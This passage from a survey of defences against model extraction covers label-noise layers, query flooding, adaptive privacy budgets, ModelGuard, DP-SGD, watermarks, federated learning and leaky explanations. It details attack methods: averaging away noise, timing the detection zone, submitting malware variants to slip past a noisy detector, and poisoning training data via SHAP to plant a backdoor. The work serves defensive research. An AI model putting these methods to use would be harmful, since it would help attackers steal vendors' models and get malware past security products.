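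### A point for a point

Xian and colleagues plot the utility of honest users against the attacker's agreement, to show how much utility honest users lose for each point of agreement the attacker loses. They consider a defence that returns the result of a fair coin toss inside a zone and the model's actual answer outside it.

If the zone holds 20% of all inputs, honest users get wrong answers 10% of the time, so utility is 90%. The attacker has two candidate models, the real one and one that gives the opposite answer everywhere in the zone. Both fit the noisy answers equally well. A random choice between them agrees with the real model on 100% of inputs half the time and on 80% the other half, or 90% on average. Under these assumptions, utility and agreement are always equal, so the defender loses one point of utility for each point of agreement removed.

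Xian and colleagues then plotted the boundary layer's published results on the chart. After 1,000 queries, utility was around 90% and agreement around 62%, but agreement was that low because the attacker had too little data. As the queries rose to 20,000, both moved toward 80%. The researchers consider this a good match with their theory.

The match is loose, because the theory needs a fair coin and the layer's coin isn't fair.

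In an appendix, Xian and colleagues prove that if every input's flip rate stays below one half, an attacker with unlimited answers recovers the model exactly. The layer meets that condition at 46.5%. For their even exchange, they also assume that honest users and attackers draw their queries from the same distribution. Customers whose inputs seldom fall in the zone would fare better.

*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025), a later theoretical paper that shares an author with the boundary layer work, finds that independent noise leaves a model easy to rebuild and that an effective defence has to fit its noise to the queries. This points to a weakness in the boundary layer, which fits its noise only partly, because the query determines whether it tosses a coin but each toss is independent of the others. For models that predict a number, the paper shows that correlated errors, which cancel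 out more slowly, can protect better for the same loss of accuracy to honest users.

Jin and colleagues reached a related result with a different method. Their service adds noise to many copies of an input and returns the majority label, which hides fine detail near each query. In a label-only extraction attack on a CIFAR-10 model, the extracted model got worse as the protected model got worse. They conclude that masking individual queries doesn't stop an attacker from learning the overall function. They didn't test the boundary layer, so this is only indirect evidence about it.

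### Moving the layer to a malware detector

Zheng and colleagues name spam filtering and malware detection as natural uses for two-class models, but none of their five datasets comes from security.

The extra computation is the smaller problem. A malware detector with 2,381 features has 4,762 corner points, so one query could need 4,762 extra evaluations of the model. The test stops early only when a label changes, so ordinary files far from the boundary need all of them. A million such files a day would need up to 4.8 billion extra evaluations, or 55,000 a second. A large vendor might manage this, because the software extracts the features only once per file and a small model can evaluate many inputs together. Testing only a sample of the features would take less computation but could miss one that changes the label. Early stopping also makes replies faster inside the zone, which could reveal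 the zone to anyone who times them unless the vendor makes all replies take the same time.

Distance is harder to fix. The experiments scaled each feature so that its smallest value became −1 and its largest 1. If the largest training file is a gigabyte, a step of 1/8 in scaled file size is about 62 megabytes. For a feature that is either present or absent, the same step gives a value that no file can have.

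A smooth model such as logistic regression may still change its answer at such a value, but a rule won't. For example, a decision tree might flag any program that calls a certain system function, with −1 for no call, 1 for a call and the dividing line at 0. The corner test moves −1 to −0.875, which is still on the same side of the line, so no corner changes the label. The layer therefore adds no noise, and the attacker gets exact answers. Raising Δ above 1 would fix that, but the zone would then include every file whose verdict depends on one such feature. The byte signatures that AVHunter located are rules of this kind.

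Suppose that a vendor solves all this and finds a zone that holds only 1% of benign files, far less than in the experiments. If customers submit 1,000,000 benign files a day, the layer produces

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.465 = 4,650

false alarms a day. Utility on these files is 99.5%, better than any result in the papers. Yet if the detector on its own wrongly flagged one benign file in a thousand, the layer would raise the daily total from 1,000 to more than 5,000. The version without an edge does worse. With the published settings, even a file at the greatest possible distance from the boundary has a 3.7% chance of a wrong answer, so a million benign files would produce at least 37,000 false alarms.

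Malware inside the zone passes at the same 46.5% rate, so an attacker who prepares five different variants there has a 96% chance of getting at least one through, without building a surrogate. The stored answers make this worse, because a variant that passes once will pass every time. If each customer's machine kept its own store instead, a single variant would get past nearly half of them.

The vendor can't avoid this by flipping only benign verdicts, because every "benign" answer would then be true and an attacker could rely on it. Withholding the verdict on borderline files and sending them to an analyst wouldn't help either, since the attacker could infer from a refusal that the file is in the zone.

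Other researchers object to the wrong answers that the noise produces. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) criticises the layer for making a provider deliberately return incorrect labels. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) calls noise defences unfeasible where safety or quality of service is critical. In its tests of two other defences that perturb inputs or outputs, the surrogate's performance fell by no more than 1% in most cases.

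## Averaging the noise away, and budgets that adapt

The boundary layer's noise can increase the number of queries an attacker needs, by an amount that depends heavily on ε and on how the attacker uses the answers. The layer's designers claim that it protects a model however many queries an attacker sends, but that can't be literally true, given Xian and colleagues' proof about flip rates below one half.

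### Repeat, average, solve

An attack on the layer appeared the year after its publication. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism*, introduced query flooding, in which the attacker sends the same inputs over and over. An overlapping team, Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, refined it. Against a logistic regression with d features, the refined attack works like this:

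1. The attacker prepares d + 1 linearly independent inputs, so that each one contributes an equation that the others don't already imply.
2. They send each input r times and average the answers. Random errors partly cancel, and the error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√r.
3. They compute a 95% confidence interval for each average. If it is too wide, they double r and try again.
4. They treat the averages as exact scores and solve the d + 1 equations for the parameters.

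For neural networks, which don't reduce to linear equations, the attacker trains a surrogate on the recovered answers instead.

The last step requires scores, but the boundary layer returns only labels. With labels coded as 0 and 1, the average at ε = 1 tends toward 0.84 or 0.16 for every input in the zone. This average reveals the class but nothing directly about the parameters, though an attacker can still train a surrogate on the recovered classes. The version of the layer without a sharp edge would give less protection, because its flip rate depends on the input's distance from the boundary. Averaging would roughly reveal that distance, which is more than an undefended label-only service reveals.

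Yan and colleagues ran the attack on four public datasets, one of them a collection of 4,601 emails for training spam filters. Agreement between the copy and the protected model stayed above 80% on all four, close to the result without a defence. In the earlier paper, Li and colleagues report agreement on three datasets of 61% to 67% after 1,000 queries and 88% after 20,000.

Both groups set the layer to ε = 1, while its designers used ε = 0.01 for their main results. At ε = 1 the layer flips only 16% of the labels in its zone, so these experiments give little evidence about the stronger setting.

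Yan and colleagues also don't say whether the layer's store of past answers, which makes averaging pointless, was switched on. They describe the layer only by its Δ and ε. Agreement rose with r, which suggests that the store was off. But agreement also rose with r when they attacked a spam filter that apparently had no noise. A noiseless filter always gives the same answer to the same input, so exact copies couldn't have helped there, and the "repeats" may have included new inputs. Li and colleagues dismiss blocking duplicate queries as impractical, but the layer answers duplicates from its store rather than blocking them.

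### The price of one label

Without the store, an attacker can cancel the noise by sending one input many times and taking the majority label. The layer's coin formula gives the number of repeats needed. For 99% confidence in the majority, the attacker needs about 1,080 repeats at ε = 0.01, where each answer is right 53.5% of the time, and nine at ε = 1.

In the threshold search with a zone of 1/8 on each side, nine of the ten inputs fell inside the zone. At ε = 0.01, an attacker who repeats each of the nine 1,080 times makes 9,720 queries and has about a 91% chance of getting all nine majority answers right. Yang and colleagues' antivirus queries took about 0.03 seconds each on a local machine, so at that speed the search would take about five minutes. At ε = 1, the search would take 81 queries and less than three seconds.

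Storing answers prevents this only for exact repeats. An attacker can change the input slightly each time, for example by altering the file's size, and each version gets a new coin toss. Nearly all the versions lie on the same side of the boundary as the original, so the most common answer is still the original's class. The vendor could instead store one answer for a whole neighbourhood of similar files, but then a single unlucky toss would mislabel every file in it, including those from honest users.

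### Learning from noisy labels

An attacker doesn't have to repeat an input. In 1988 Dana Angluin and Philip Laird showed that a learner can recover a rule from examples whose labels are randomly wrong, as long as fewer than half are wrong. In 2020 Varun Chandrasekaran and others linked model extraction to active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. These ideas suggest an attack that sends a new input every time, so the store has no effect.

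Suppose that the layer flips each label independently with probability η. The true model then disagrees with the noisy labels on a share η of the inputs. A candidate copy that is wrong on a share e of the inputs disagrees with the noisy labels on a share

η + e(1 − 2η)

The attacker looks for the candidate with the fewest disagreements. What gives a bad candidate away is the gap e(1 − 2η), which would be e without noise. Since detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many labels, noise multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2η)². Substituting the boundary layer's flip rate gives

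1/(1 − 2η)² = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

where the e on the right is the base of natural logarithms. This is about 200 at ε = 0.01 and 2.2 at ε = 1. The second formula is a derivation from the layer's coin, not a published result, and it holds only under certain assumptions. The flips must be independent, the inputs must all be new, and the attacker must be able to find the best-fitting candidate, which for some kinds of model is computationally very hard. The multiplier also applies only inside the zone, because the labels outside it are clean.

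Lowering ε helps the defender more than the rise in wrong answers suggests. Going from ε = 1 to ε = 0.01 roughly triples the wrong answers in the zone, but the attacker needs about ninety times as many queries for each useful label. Still, even a 200-fold increase in queries only delays extraction, and an attacker who runs the scanner on their own machine may not mind the wait.

In the experiments, the attackers' agreement looked level at 20,000 queries, but that doesn't show it would stay level at two million. At ε = 0.01, 20,000 queries inside the zone give about as much information as 100 clean labels, which is hardly enough to fit a model with a hundred features.

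But lack of information can't be the whole explanation. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.64 should make the same queries about sixty times as informative, yet in the designers' own tests it changed agreement by at most four points. The attacker was probably wasting most of that information. Line search treats every answer as correct, so one wrong label makes it search the wrong half of the interval. A learner built for noisy labels should do better, especially at the weaker settings.

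Li and colleagues' results at ε = 1 also flatten on two of their three datasets, at about 88% from 10,000 queries onward. One of the two has only 100 flowers, 30 of them held out for testing, so a single flower changes the result by more than three percentage points. By 10,000 queries the attacker should have had plenty of information, but the formula gives the number of labels an ideal learner needs, and the copies in these tests evidently fell short of that ideal.

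### A monitor and a shrinking budget

According to both query-flooding papers, the attack works because ε is fixed. If every answer carries noise from the same distribution, averaging the answers will remove it. Yan and colleagues propose adding more noise as the attacker learns more, which requires an estimate of how much the attacker has learned.

Their monitor joins each query and its answer into one record and measures how strongly that record correlates with the vendor's training data. It weights the result by the information (entropy) in the training data, then subtracts whatever earlier queries already covered. The estimated extraction status is the total as a share of all the information in the training set. An older alarm by Manish Kesarwani and others (2018) uses a decision tree as a stand-in for the copy, which is slower and loses information when the real model is complex.

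The vendor sets a total budget ε and a limit L_t on the leakage it will tolerate. When the leakage so far is L_i, the next answer gets

ε_i = √(p(L_t − L_i)), with p = 9ε²/(4L_t³)

The value of p makes the area under this curve equal to the total budget. In the paper's own example, L_t is 10 and ε is 20/3, so p is 0.1 and the first answer gets ε_i = 1. Combining the curve with the boundary layer's coin and the cost formula shows how the defence would tighten:

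| Share of the leakage limit used | ε for the next answer | Labels flipped in the zone | Noisy labels per clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 16% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 21% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 30% | 6.4 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 39% | 20 |

The noise stays light along most of the curve. The published algorithm recalculates the curve from the remaining budget, so in practice ε falls sooner, but the attacker still learns most easily at the start. Yan and colleagues chose this shape to spare honest users from heavy noise.

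They compared the two alarms on a spam filter with 46 features. The filter's owner wanted a warning at 60% extraction. The attack repeats a set of 47 queries.

| Repeats | Queries | True agreement | New monitor's estimate | Older alarm's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 799 | 69.90% | 60.74% | 29.47% |
| 36 | 1,692 | 89.94% | 82.38% | 60.04% |

The new monitor would have raised the alarm about 900 queries earlier, before the copy gained its last 20 points of agreement. That would still have been late, because agreement had already reached almost 70%. The estimates and the agreement figures also aren't on quite the same scale, because a copy that guesses at random between two classes agrees with the target half the time, while a monitor of leaked information should start at zero.

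With the adaptive budget, the copies' accuracy stayed between 50% and 60% under query flooding. Li and colleagues' own defence did about as well. It puts incoming queries into random groups, calculates a separate budget for each group, and adds Gaussian noise to both the queries and the answers. Agreement stayed near 50% and rose only to between 55% and 63% when they deliberately set the budget twenty times too high.

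These results look almost too good, because the protected models still gave honest users useful answers. Yan and colleagues' models were about 84% to 96% accurate, measured with 20,000 queries, and Li and colleagues' was about 86% accurate. An attacker could send ordinary emails, each one once, and train a surrogate on the equally accurate labels it got back. If 16% of the labels are wrong at random, the cost formula gives a multiplier of only 2.2. Query flooding doesn't exploit this, because it concentrates its queries on a small set of inputs and relies on averaging. The near-random copies therefore show only that the defences defeat averaging. The formula suggests that they wouldn't stop a surrogate trained on ordinary inputs for long.

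Yan and colleagues concede that their defence slows extraction but doesn't eliminate it, and that it works less well on models with many features. The defence also depends on attributing queries to the right user, which attackers can make difficult by using many accounts.

### Undoing the distortion

Averaging works only on random noise. Several defences distort scores in a fixed way, so that the same input always gets the same wrong scores. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests D-DAE, an attack on such defences that Yanjiao Chen and others published in 2023. The attacker trains small models, distorts their scores as the defence would, and uses the pairs of clean and distorted scores to train a neural network to reverse the distortion. The attacker then passes the target's scores through this network and trains the surrogate on the results. D-DAE also includes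 a detector to identify which defence the target uses.

D-DAE is effective against MAD, an older defence that picks the distortion that most misdirects the surrogate's training. On a dataset of photographs in 256 categories, MAD cut the surrogate's accuracy from 83.00% to 66.20% when the attacker used the distorted answers unchanged, and D-DAE raised it back to 80.16%.

Tang and colleagues designed ModelGuard for an attacker who knows the defence, can reproduce its distortion and has unlimited queries. They exclude random noise because this attacker could average it out by repeating each query. Both versions keep the top class unchanged and limit how far the scores may move. ModelGuard-W makes the scores as misleading as it can to someone who takes them at face value. ModelGuard-S groups similar sets of scores and returns one representative set for the whole group, so nobody can tell from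 the answer which set was the true one.

The researchers also built a stronger attack than D-DAE. It lists many possible clean answers with the distorted answer each would produce, then averages the clean answers whose distorted versions match what the service returned. In the tests, the attack drew its candidates from near the true answer, which a real attacker wouldn't know, so the results may overstate the danger.

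They attacked image classifiers with 50,000 queries in the main tests. The table gives the highest agreement that any of their attacks achieved.

| Dataset | Classes | No defence | ModelGuard-W | ModelGuard-S | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 87.94% | 85.00% | 79.05% | 78.39% |
| CUB200 | 200 | 79.67% | 73.85% | 59.27% | 57.59% |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 72.05% | 67.35% | 64.18% | 65.67% |
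| CIFAR10 | 10 | 89.72% | 87.97% | 87.14% | 88.12% |

ModelGuard-W shows why it matters to test against an attacker who adapts. On Caltech256, an attacker who trusted its answers got a surrogate with only 56.02% accuracy, the lowest for any defence in that comparison. An attacker who knew the defence got 80.83%, almost as much as with no defence. Knowing the defence helped much less against ModelGuard-S, where it raised the surrogate's accuracy from 71.72% to 75.17%.

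Of the defences in this exchange, only ModelGuard was tested by its own designers against attacks tailored to it. The boundary layer's designers tested it against line search and ActiveThief, neither of which accounts for its noise. Yan's and Li's groups tested their own defences against query flooding, which adapts to a fixed budget but not to one that changes.

For security products, the table's last column and last row matter most. ModelGuard-S protects about as well as withholding the scores altogether, but still gives honest users scores of some value. An antivirus product that returns only a verdict already withholds its scores. With ten classes, even the best defence lowered agreement by less than three points. Tang and colleagues attribute this to how much an attacker can learn from labels when there are few classes, and a malware detector has only two.

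The design of ModelGuard-S supports the boundary layer's use of a store. Tang and colleagues tried a version that always returned the nearest representative, so an answer could change as new groups formed. On a second pass through 50,000 Caltech256 queries, 2,335 answers had changed. For those queries, averaging the two answers cut the mean distance from the true scores by about a third. ModelGuard-S therefore always returns the first representative that fits, so a repeated query gets the same answer.

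### Errors that don't cancel

Wang and colleagues explain more generally why independent noise fails. Their Model Privacy framework pairs a fixed level of error for honest users with the rate at which the attacker's copy improves with more queries. If the model is a smooth function of one input and the attacker averages nearby answers, the copy's squared error under independent noise falls as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of queries. Sending a thousand times as many queries therefore cuts the error a hundredfold. If the service instead adds the same constant to every answer, the squared error never falls below the square of that constant.

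They tested the idea on a hate-speech detector trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Without a defence, 1,000 queries produced a copy with 85% accuracy. At one cent per query, the attack cost $10. Paying people one cent each to label the detector's roughly 160,000 training comments would cost more than $1,000. Randomly shuffling the scores between the two classes barely hindered the attacker. The defence that worked, Misleading Shift, finds the most common class in the attacker's queries and pushes every answer toward it, so the copies put nearly every comment in that class.

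The attackers in this test trained on the answers without altering them. With two classes, Misleading Shift adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and an attacker who suspects this can subtract it. The attacker might be able to estimate the amount from a few comments whose true scores are easy to guess. A constant offset has the same weakness, so although it is guaranteed never to average out, it protects much less against an attacker who knows it is there.

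Correlated noise is harder to subtract, but how the service can apply it depends on how the attacker sends queries. If the queries arrive in one batch, the service can sort them by value and give neighbouring inputs similar errors, which the attacker can't remove by averaging neighbours. If the attacker sends queries one at a time and expects immediate replies, the service can correlate errors only in order of arrival. Wang and colleagues note that this may let the attacker learn faster.

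Attackers have meanwhile reduced the number of answers they need. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) copied models that classify the nodes of a graph, using only the labels those models returned. Their attacker starts with a large set of unlabelled data from the same source as the target's training data. One part of the surrogate turns each node into a list of numbers. The attacker either leaves this part's parameters random or trains it on the unlabelled data, and neither requires queries to the target. The attacker then sorts the nodes into as many clusters as it has queries, asks the target to label one node from each cluster, and trains a small classifier on those labels.

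On one dataset, 100 queries produced a copy with 91% accuracy. The best earlier method needed about 5,000 queries and more detailed answers to reach that accuracy. Podhajski and colleagues report that the attack also works with a defence in place. If a service flipped a tenth of its labels at random, the attacker would need about 156 queries instead of 100, according to the query formula. An adaptive budget might not help much either, because such a short attack could end before the noise increases.

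## Adding noise during training or to explanations

An adaptive budget relies on an estimate of how much an attacker has learned, and it may tighten too late. A vendor could avoid this problem by adding noise once, while training the detector, and then giving everyone exact answers. No number of queries can average that noise away, because it is part of the finished model. But this noise is meant to hide the training records, and an attacker can copy the model like any other.

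### Clip, add noise, count

A neural network learns by gradient descent. For each training record, the software calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how the error on that record changes with the parameter. It then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands of times, each time with a small random batch of records. In 2016 Martín Abadi and others published a private version, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* describes as the most popular algorithm of its kind. Each step works like this:

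1. Pick a random batch of about B records.
2. Calculate the gradient of each record separately, and scale down any gradient longer than a limit C until its length is C.
3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
4. Divide by B, multiply by the learning rate η and subtract the result from the parameters.
5. Add the cost of the step to a running total of ε.

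The first four steps amount to

w_new = w_old − (η/B) · (Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + σC·χ)

where w stands for the parameters, gᵢ for the gradient of record i and χ for a list of random draws from a standard normal distribution.

Clipping is necessary because one unusual file could have a gradient a thousand times as long as the others, and noise sized for ordinary files wouldn't hide it. After clipping, adding or removing a record changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, and the noise is scaled to σ times C. The privacy lost in each step depends on σ, which researchers call the noise multiplier, and on how likely a record is to be in the batch.

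The calculated privacy loss of a training run depends heavily on how the losses from each step are combined. If each of 10,000 steps has an ε of 0.01, simple addition gives a total of 100, which guarantees almost nothing. The advanced composition theorem gives a total of about 5.8, because the steps rarely all leak in the same direction, but it adds 10⁻⁵ to δ. The accounting methods in current software give even lower totals.

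The result is the (ε, δ) inequality from the definition of differential privacy, where M is now the whole training run and its output is the finished parameters. Hayes and Mahloujifar (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, note that people usually read the inequality as a guarantee against membership inference, which is finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. The guarantee also covers attacks that try to reconstruct a record, and a vendor who worries only about those can use less noise. This might suit a spam filter, if the text of a customer's email is confidential but the fact that the vendor used it isn't. However, they found that settings with the same ε and δ can differ considerably in how often reconstruction succeeds, so ε alone is a poor guide to that risk.

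### What a copy inherits

Suppose that an attacker queries a detector trained in this way and builds a surrogate. Let g stand for everything the attacker does, from choosing the first query to training the surrogate. For any set S of surrogates, let T be the set of detectors that would lead the attacker to a surrogate in S. Then, for neighbouring training sets D₁ and D₂,

Pr[g(M(D₁)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D₁) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(M(D₂)) ∈ S] + δ

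If the attacker makes random choices, the same argument holds for each possible outcome of those choices and therefore on average. This is the post-processing rule. It means that the surrogate can't reveal more about a training record than ε and δ allow, whether the attacker sent ten queries or ten billion. (Noise on the answers has no such advantage when its purpose is to protect training records, since each answer then uses up some of the budget.)

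Attackers can search a stolen copy of a model for training data for as long as they like, but a vendor that trained it on customers' mail with a small ε has limited what they can find. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) apply the same rule to explanations in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a label for survey papers). An explanation computed only from a privately trained model can't weaken the guarantee for the training data. They add that an attacker can still extract the model's function.

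The derivation puts no condition on g, so g could return the detector unchanged. The surrogate would then agree with the target on every input, and the inequality would still hold. The guarantee therefore sets no upper limit on agreement, however small ε is.

Even ε = 0 doesn't protect a detector against extraction. If an engineer sets the detector's threshold without looking at any data, there are no training records to reveal, but the threshold search still works.

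PATE, or private aggregation of teacher ensembles, is a private training method that makes a copy on purpose. It trains several "teacher" models on separate private datasets, has them vote on the labels of public data, and adds noise to the votes. A "student" model then learns from the results, much as a surrogate would. The owner can publish the student without weakening the privacy guarantee.

### Extraction from privately trained models

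Noise in training could still hinder copying as a side effect, but the few available measurements disagree. *GAMIN* (2019) describes an attack that trains a surrogate while searching for inputs typical of a chosen class. It reports that surrogates matched a small digit classifier with a fidelity of 0.73 when the classifier was trained ordinarily and 0.74 when it was trained privately. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026), which tested private training for devices such as sensors, concludes that more noise typically makes extraction harder but the model less accurate, and that DP-SGD alone does not prevent extraction.

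Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues, in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025), attacked networks that predict whether a Californian house costs more than the median. The attacker received an explanation with each answer. With up to 1,000 queries, the surrogate's agreement with the target reached 80% for an ordinary network, 76% for one trained at a noise level of 0.1 and 75% for one trained at 0.5. This reduction of four to five percentage points is roughly what the boundary layer achieved against some attacks.

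The privacy guarantee probably did not contribute to the drop in agreement, though. Ezzeddine and colleagues report noise levels but no ε. If 0.1 is the noise multiplier, as seems likely from their software, a single training step can have an ε of more than 50, yet most of the drop had already occurred at that level. The noise may have made the network's boundary more irregular and so harder for a small surrogate to match. They also don't make clear whether the attacker trained with the noisy optimiser, which would have handicapped the attacker needlessly.

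Private training can also interfere with other protections, such as watermarking, a common way for a vendor to prove copying it couldn't prevent. The vendor adds some odd inputs with fixed labels to the training data, and a model that later gives those inputs the same labels is probably a copy. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, tested watermarks of 100 images with DP-SGD at ε = 3.

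| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, ε = 3 | Watermark labels reproduced, ordinary training | Watermark labels reproduced, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99% | 98% | 97% | 36% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91% | 86% | 99% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 92% | 38% | 97% | 12% |

All three datasets have ten classes, so random guessing would reproduce about 10% of the labels. On CIFAR-10, the watermark is almost gone and the model has lost most of its usefulness, though Szyller and Asokan note that other private methods do better on that dataset. A vendor that adopted DP-SGD to defend against copying might therefore fail to stop it and also lose the evidence of it.

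Another ownership test, dataset inference, still worked. It checks whether a suspect model responds differently to the owner's training data than to other data. But it also gave false positives for models that Szyller and Asokan had trained on separate data of the same kind. Security vendors share many malware samples, so false accusations would be a real danger for them.

Protecting a model against evasion can also conflict with protecting it against extraction. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes to its inputs, is a natural choice for a malware detector. *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) found that adversarially trained image models were easier to extract than ordinary ones, and that the copies inherited some of their robustness.

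### Why rare attacks suffer most

The watermark disappeared because the network had to memorise it. In *SoK*, a survey of how defences affect each other, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) measure how much a model memorises a record by training it with and without that record. The score is the probability that the model labels the record correctly when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. They report that models memorise outliers and records from small classes most, and that models need this memorisation to be accurate on new data.

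Differential privacy limits this score directly. With δ = 0, the definition implies that it can't exceed

(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

which is 0.05 for ε = 0.1, 0.46 for ε = 1 and 0.91 for ε = 3. Privacy and memorisation are opposites here, and a detector may have learned its rare attacks by memorising a handful of examples.

If a detector trained without any example of a new attack has a 1% chance of flagging it, adding one training example at ε = 1 can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. Each further example multiplies the limit by 2.7 again, so three examples allow at most 20%, and reaching 90% takes at least five. At ε = 0.1, reaching 90% takes at least 45. These limits follow from the definition of differential privacy, so they apply to every training method that satisfies it. They don't meaningfully restrict detection of a common attack with thousands of training examples.

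DP-SGD limits memorisation more than the definition of differential privacy requires. At ε = 3 the definition would let a network memorise nearly every watermark image, yet the networks reproduced only 12% to 36% of the labels. One reason is clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit. When a network misclassifies a record, the gradient tends to be long, and in ordinary training a single long gradient can outweigh many short ones. If a rare attack has a gradient of length 50 and the limit is 1, clipping removes 98% of its influence, while ordinary records with gradients below the limit are unaffected.

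The noise then hides much of what is left. Suppose 20 of 100,000 network flows belong to a rare attack, and the network is trained in batches of 1,000 with a noise multiplier of 1. About 82% of batches contain no example of the attack. When an example appears, its contribution has length at most C, and the noise in that direction is typically as large. Over 1,000 steps, the 20 flows contribute up to 200C in total while the noise builds up to about 32C, so the network could still learn the attack if all the contributions pointed the same way. With only three flows, the total is at most 30C, which is about the same size as the noise. An attack with 20,000 flows would contribute up to 200,000C.

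Overall accuracy can hide such losses. Ezzeddine and colleagues also trained networks to tell from brain recordings whether a person's eyes were open. At the highest noise level, accuracy fell from 94% to 85%, but recall, the share of positive cases found, fell from 90% to 66%. Neither class is rare in that dataset. For a malware detector, recall is the share of malware caught, so the same fall would more than triple the number of samples missed.

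The size of the model also matters, because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* compared three networks on FordA, a dataset for detecting faults in a car subsystem from sensor data. Without noise, AlexNet, the largest network, was the most accurate, at 92%. When the noise multiplier rose from 0.1 to 0.7, its accuracy fell by 35%, while that of the two smaller networks fell by 13% to 18%. Fault detection is the closest of these tasks to intrusion detection, but an intrusion detector must detect much rarer events.

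Szyller and Asokan restored most of the watermark by adding noise when training on all the other data but not when training on the watermark images. The networks reproduced 97% and 99% of the watermark labels on the two simpler datasets and 67% on CIFAR-10. Szyller and Asokan ask whether the result still counts as private. It does for the other records, because a step that uses only the current parameters and the watermark images is post-processing.

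Anti-malware vendors could use the same method. Samples from public malware collections don't need the protection that customers' files do, so a vendor could train on rare public samples without adding noise. This wouldn't help with an attack that has appeared only in one customer's confidential traffic.

### Sharing a detector between organisations

In each round of federated learning, a coordinating server averages the member organisations' updates to produce the next version of the shared model. An update can reveal a lot about the data used to compute it, so many systems add secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates to the server.

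Suppose that three hospitals have updates of 4, 7 and 1 for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the first and second hospitals share 50, the first and third share 20, and the second and third share 90, they send

4 + 50 + 20 = 74, 7 − 50 + 90 = 47, 1 − 20 − 90 = −109

The three masked numbers add up to 12, the same as 4 + 7 + 1, and reveal nothing else to the server about the hospitals' updates. (Real systems use modular arithmetic, so each masked number looks completely random.) But if two of the hospitals pool what they know, they can subtract their own updates from the sum to get the third's.

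None of this hides the detector from the hospitals, because each one needs the current parameters in every round to calculate its update. Duddu and colleagues therefore class federated learning as white-box access, where an attacker can inspect the model itself. A dishonest employee at one hospital already has the model, so query limits and noise on the answers offer no protection against this person.

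Secure aggregation also makes poisoning harder to catch. A member can send an update that trains the shared detector to ignore certain malware. Duddu and colleagues describe defences in which the server removes such outliers before averaging, but a server that sees only the sum can't identify them without further cryptography.

The members can add differential privacy to limit what the finished model reveals about their data, but they have to choose whether to protect single records or each hospital's whole contribution. Protecting single records leaves patterns that recur throughout one hospital's traffic exposed. Protecting whole contributions limits how much the model can learn from any one hospital, including about attacks that only that hospital has seen, which are a large part of the reason for sharing. At ε = 1, the hospital's data can make such an attack at most 2.7 times as likely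 to be flagged, even if the hospital recorded it ten thousand times.

PATE has the same difficulty. If each organisation trains one teacher, the only teacher that recognises a new attack loses the vote.

### What explanations give away

Security analysts want to know why a detector flagged a file, so some products return an explanation with the verdict. One popular method, SHAP, assigns each feature a share of the score. A gradient explanation shows how the score would change with each feature. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly altered input that gets the opposite verdict.

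All of these reveal more about the model than a verdict does. Locating the flat boundary of a detector with 100 features took 1,000 label queries, but one gradient gives all 100 weights. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment in which a copy of a digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after ten gradient queries, whereas reaching it with labels took 1,000 queries. Counterfactuals save the attacker the boundary search. If a file scores 0.5 and the threshold is 0.637, a good counterfactual might score 0.638, which locates the threshold about as well as ten verdicts. In some attacks, the attacker then requests the counterfactual of the counterfactual to get a point on each side of the boundary. Other attacks use counterfactuals to recover decision trees and random forests exactly.

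An explanation may also expose the file it describes. Oksuz and colleagues cite work showing that someone who obtains a report with exact SHAP values for a linear regression model can reconstruct the input without error. Private training doesn't protect the customer's file, because it was never a training record. Vendors have to control who can read such reports and how long they keep them.

### XRand and poisoned training data

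*XRand* (2022) defends a malware detector's explanations against use in a backdoor attack. In this attack, the attacker uses SHAP values to find features that the detector treats as signs of harmless software. The attacker then creates harmless files with an unusual combination of those features and plants them where the vendor collects training data. The next version of the detector learns to classify files with that combination as harmless, and the attacker adds the combination to real malware.

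XRand uses local differential privacy, which adds noise to each item before its release and limits how well anyone can tell one possible true value from another. It randomises SHAP values only within a small set of the features that point most strongly toward harmless software, such as the top ten. In one illustrated case, the randomised explanation differed slightly from the original in fewer than ten of 2,351 features. At ε = 1 and ε = 10, the randomised explanations scored about as well as the originals on a measure of how faithfully they reflect the model.

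The defence worked well against the backdoor for every ε from 0.1 to 10, a surprisingly wide range. At ε = 10, the probabilities can differ by a factor of about 22,000, so the formal limit provides little protection. The attack probably failed there because it depends on correctly identifying a few top features. An attacker who expected the noise might request explanations for many similar files and average them.

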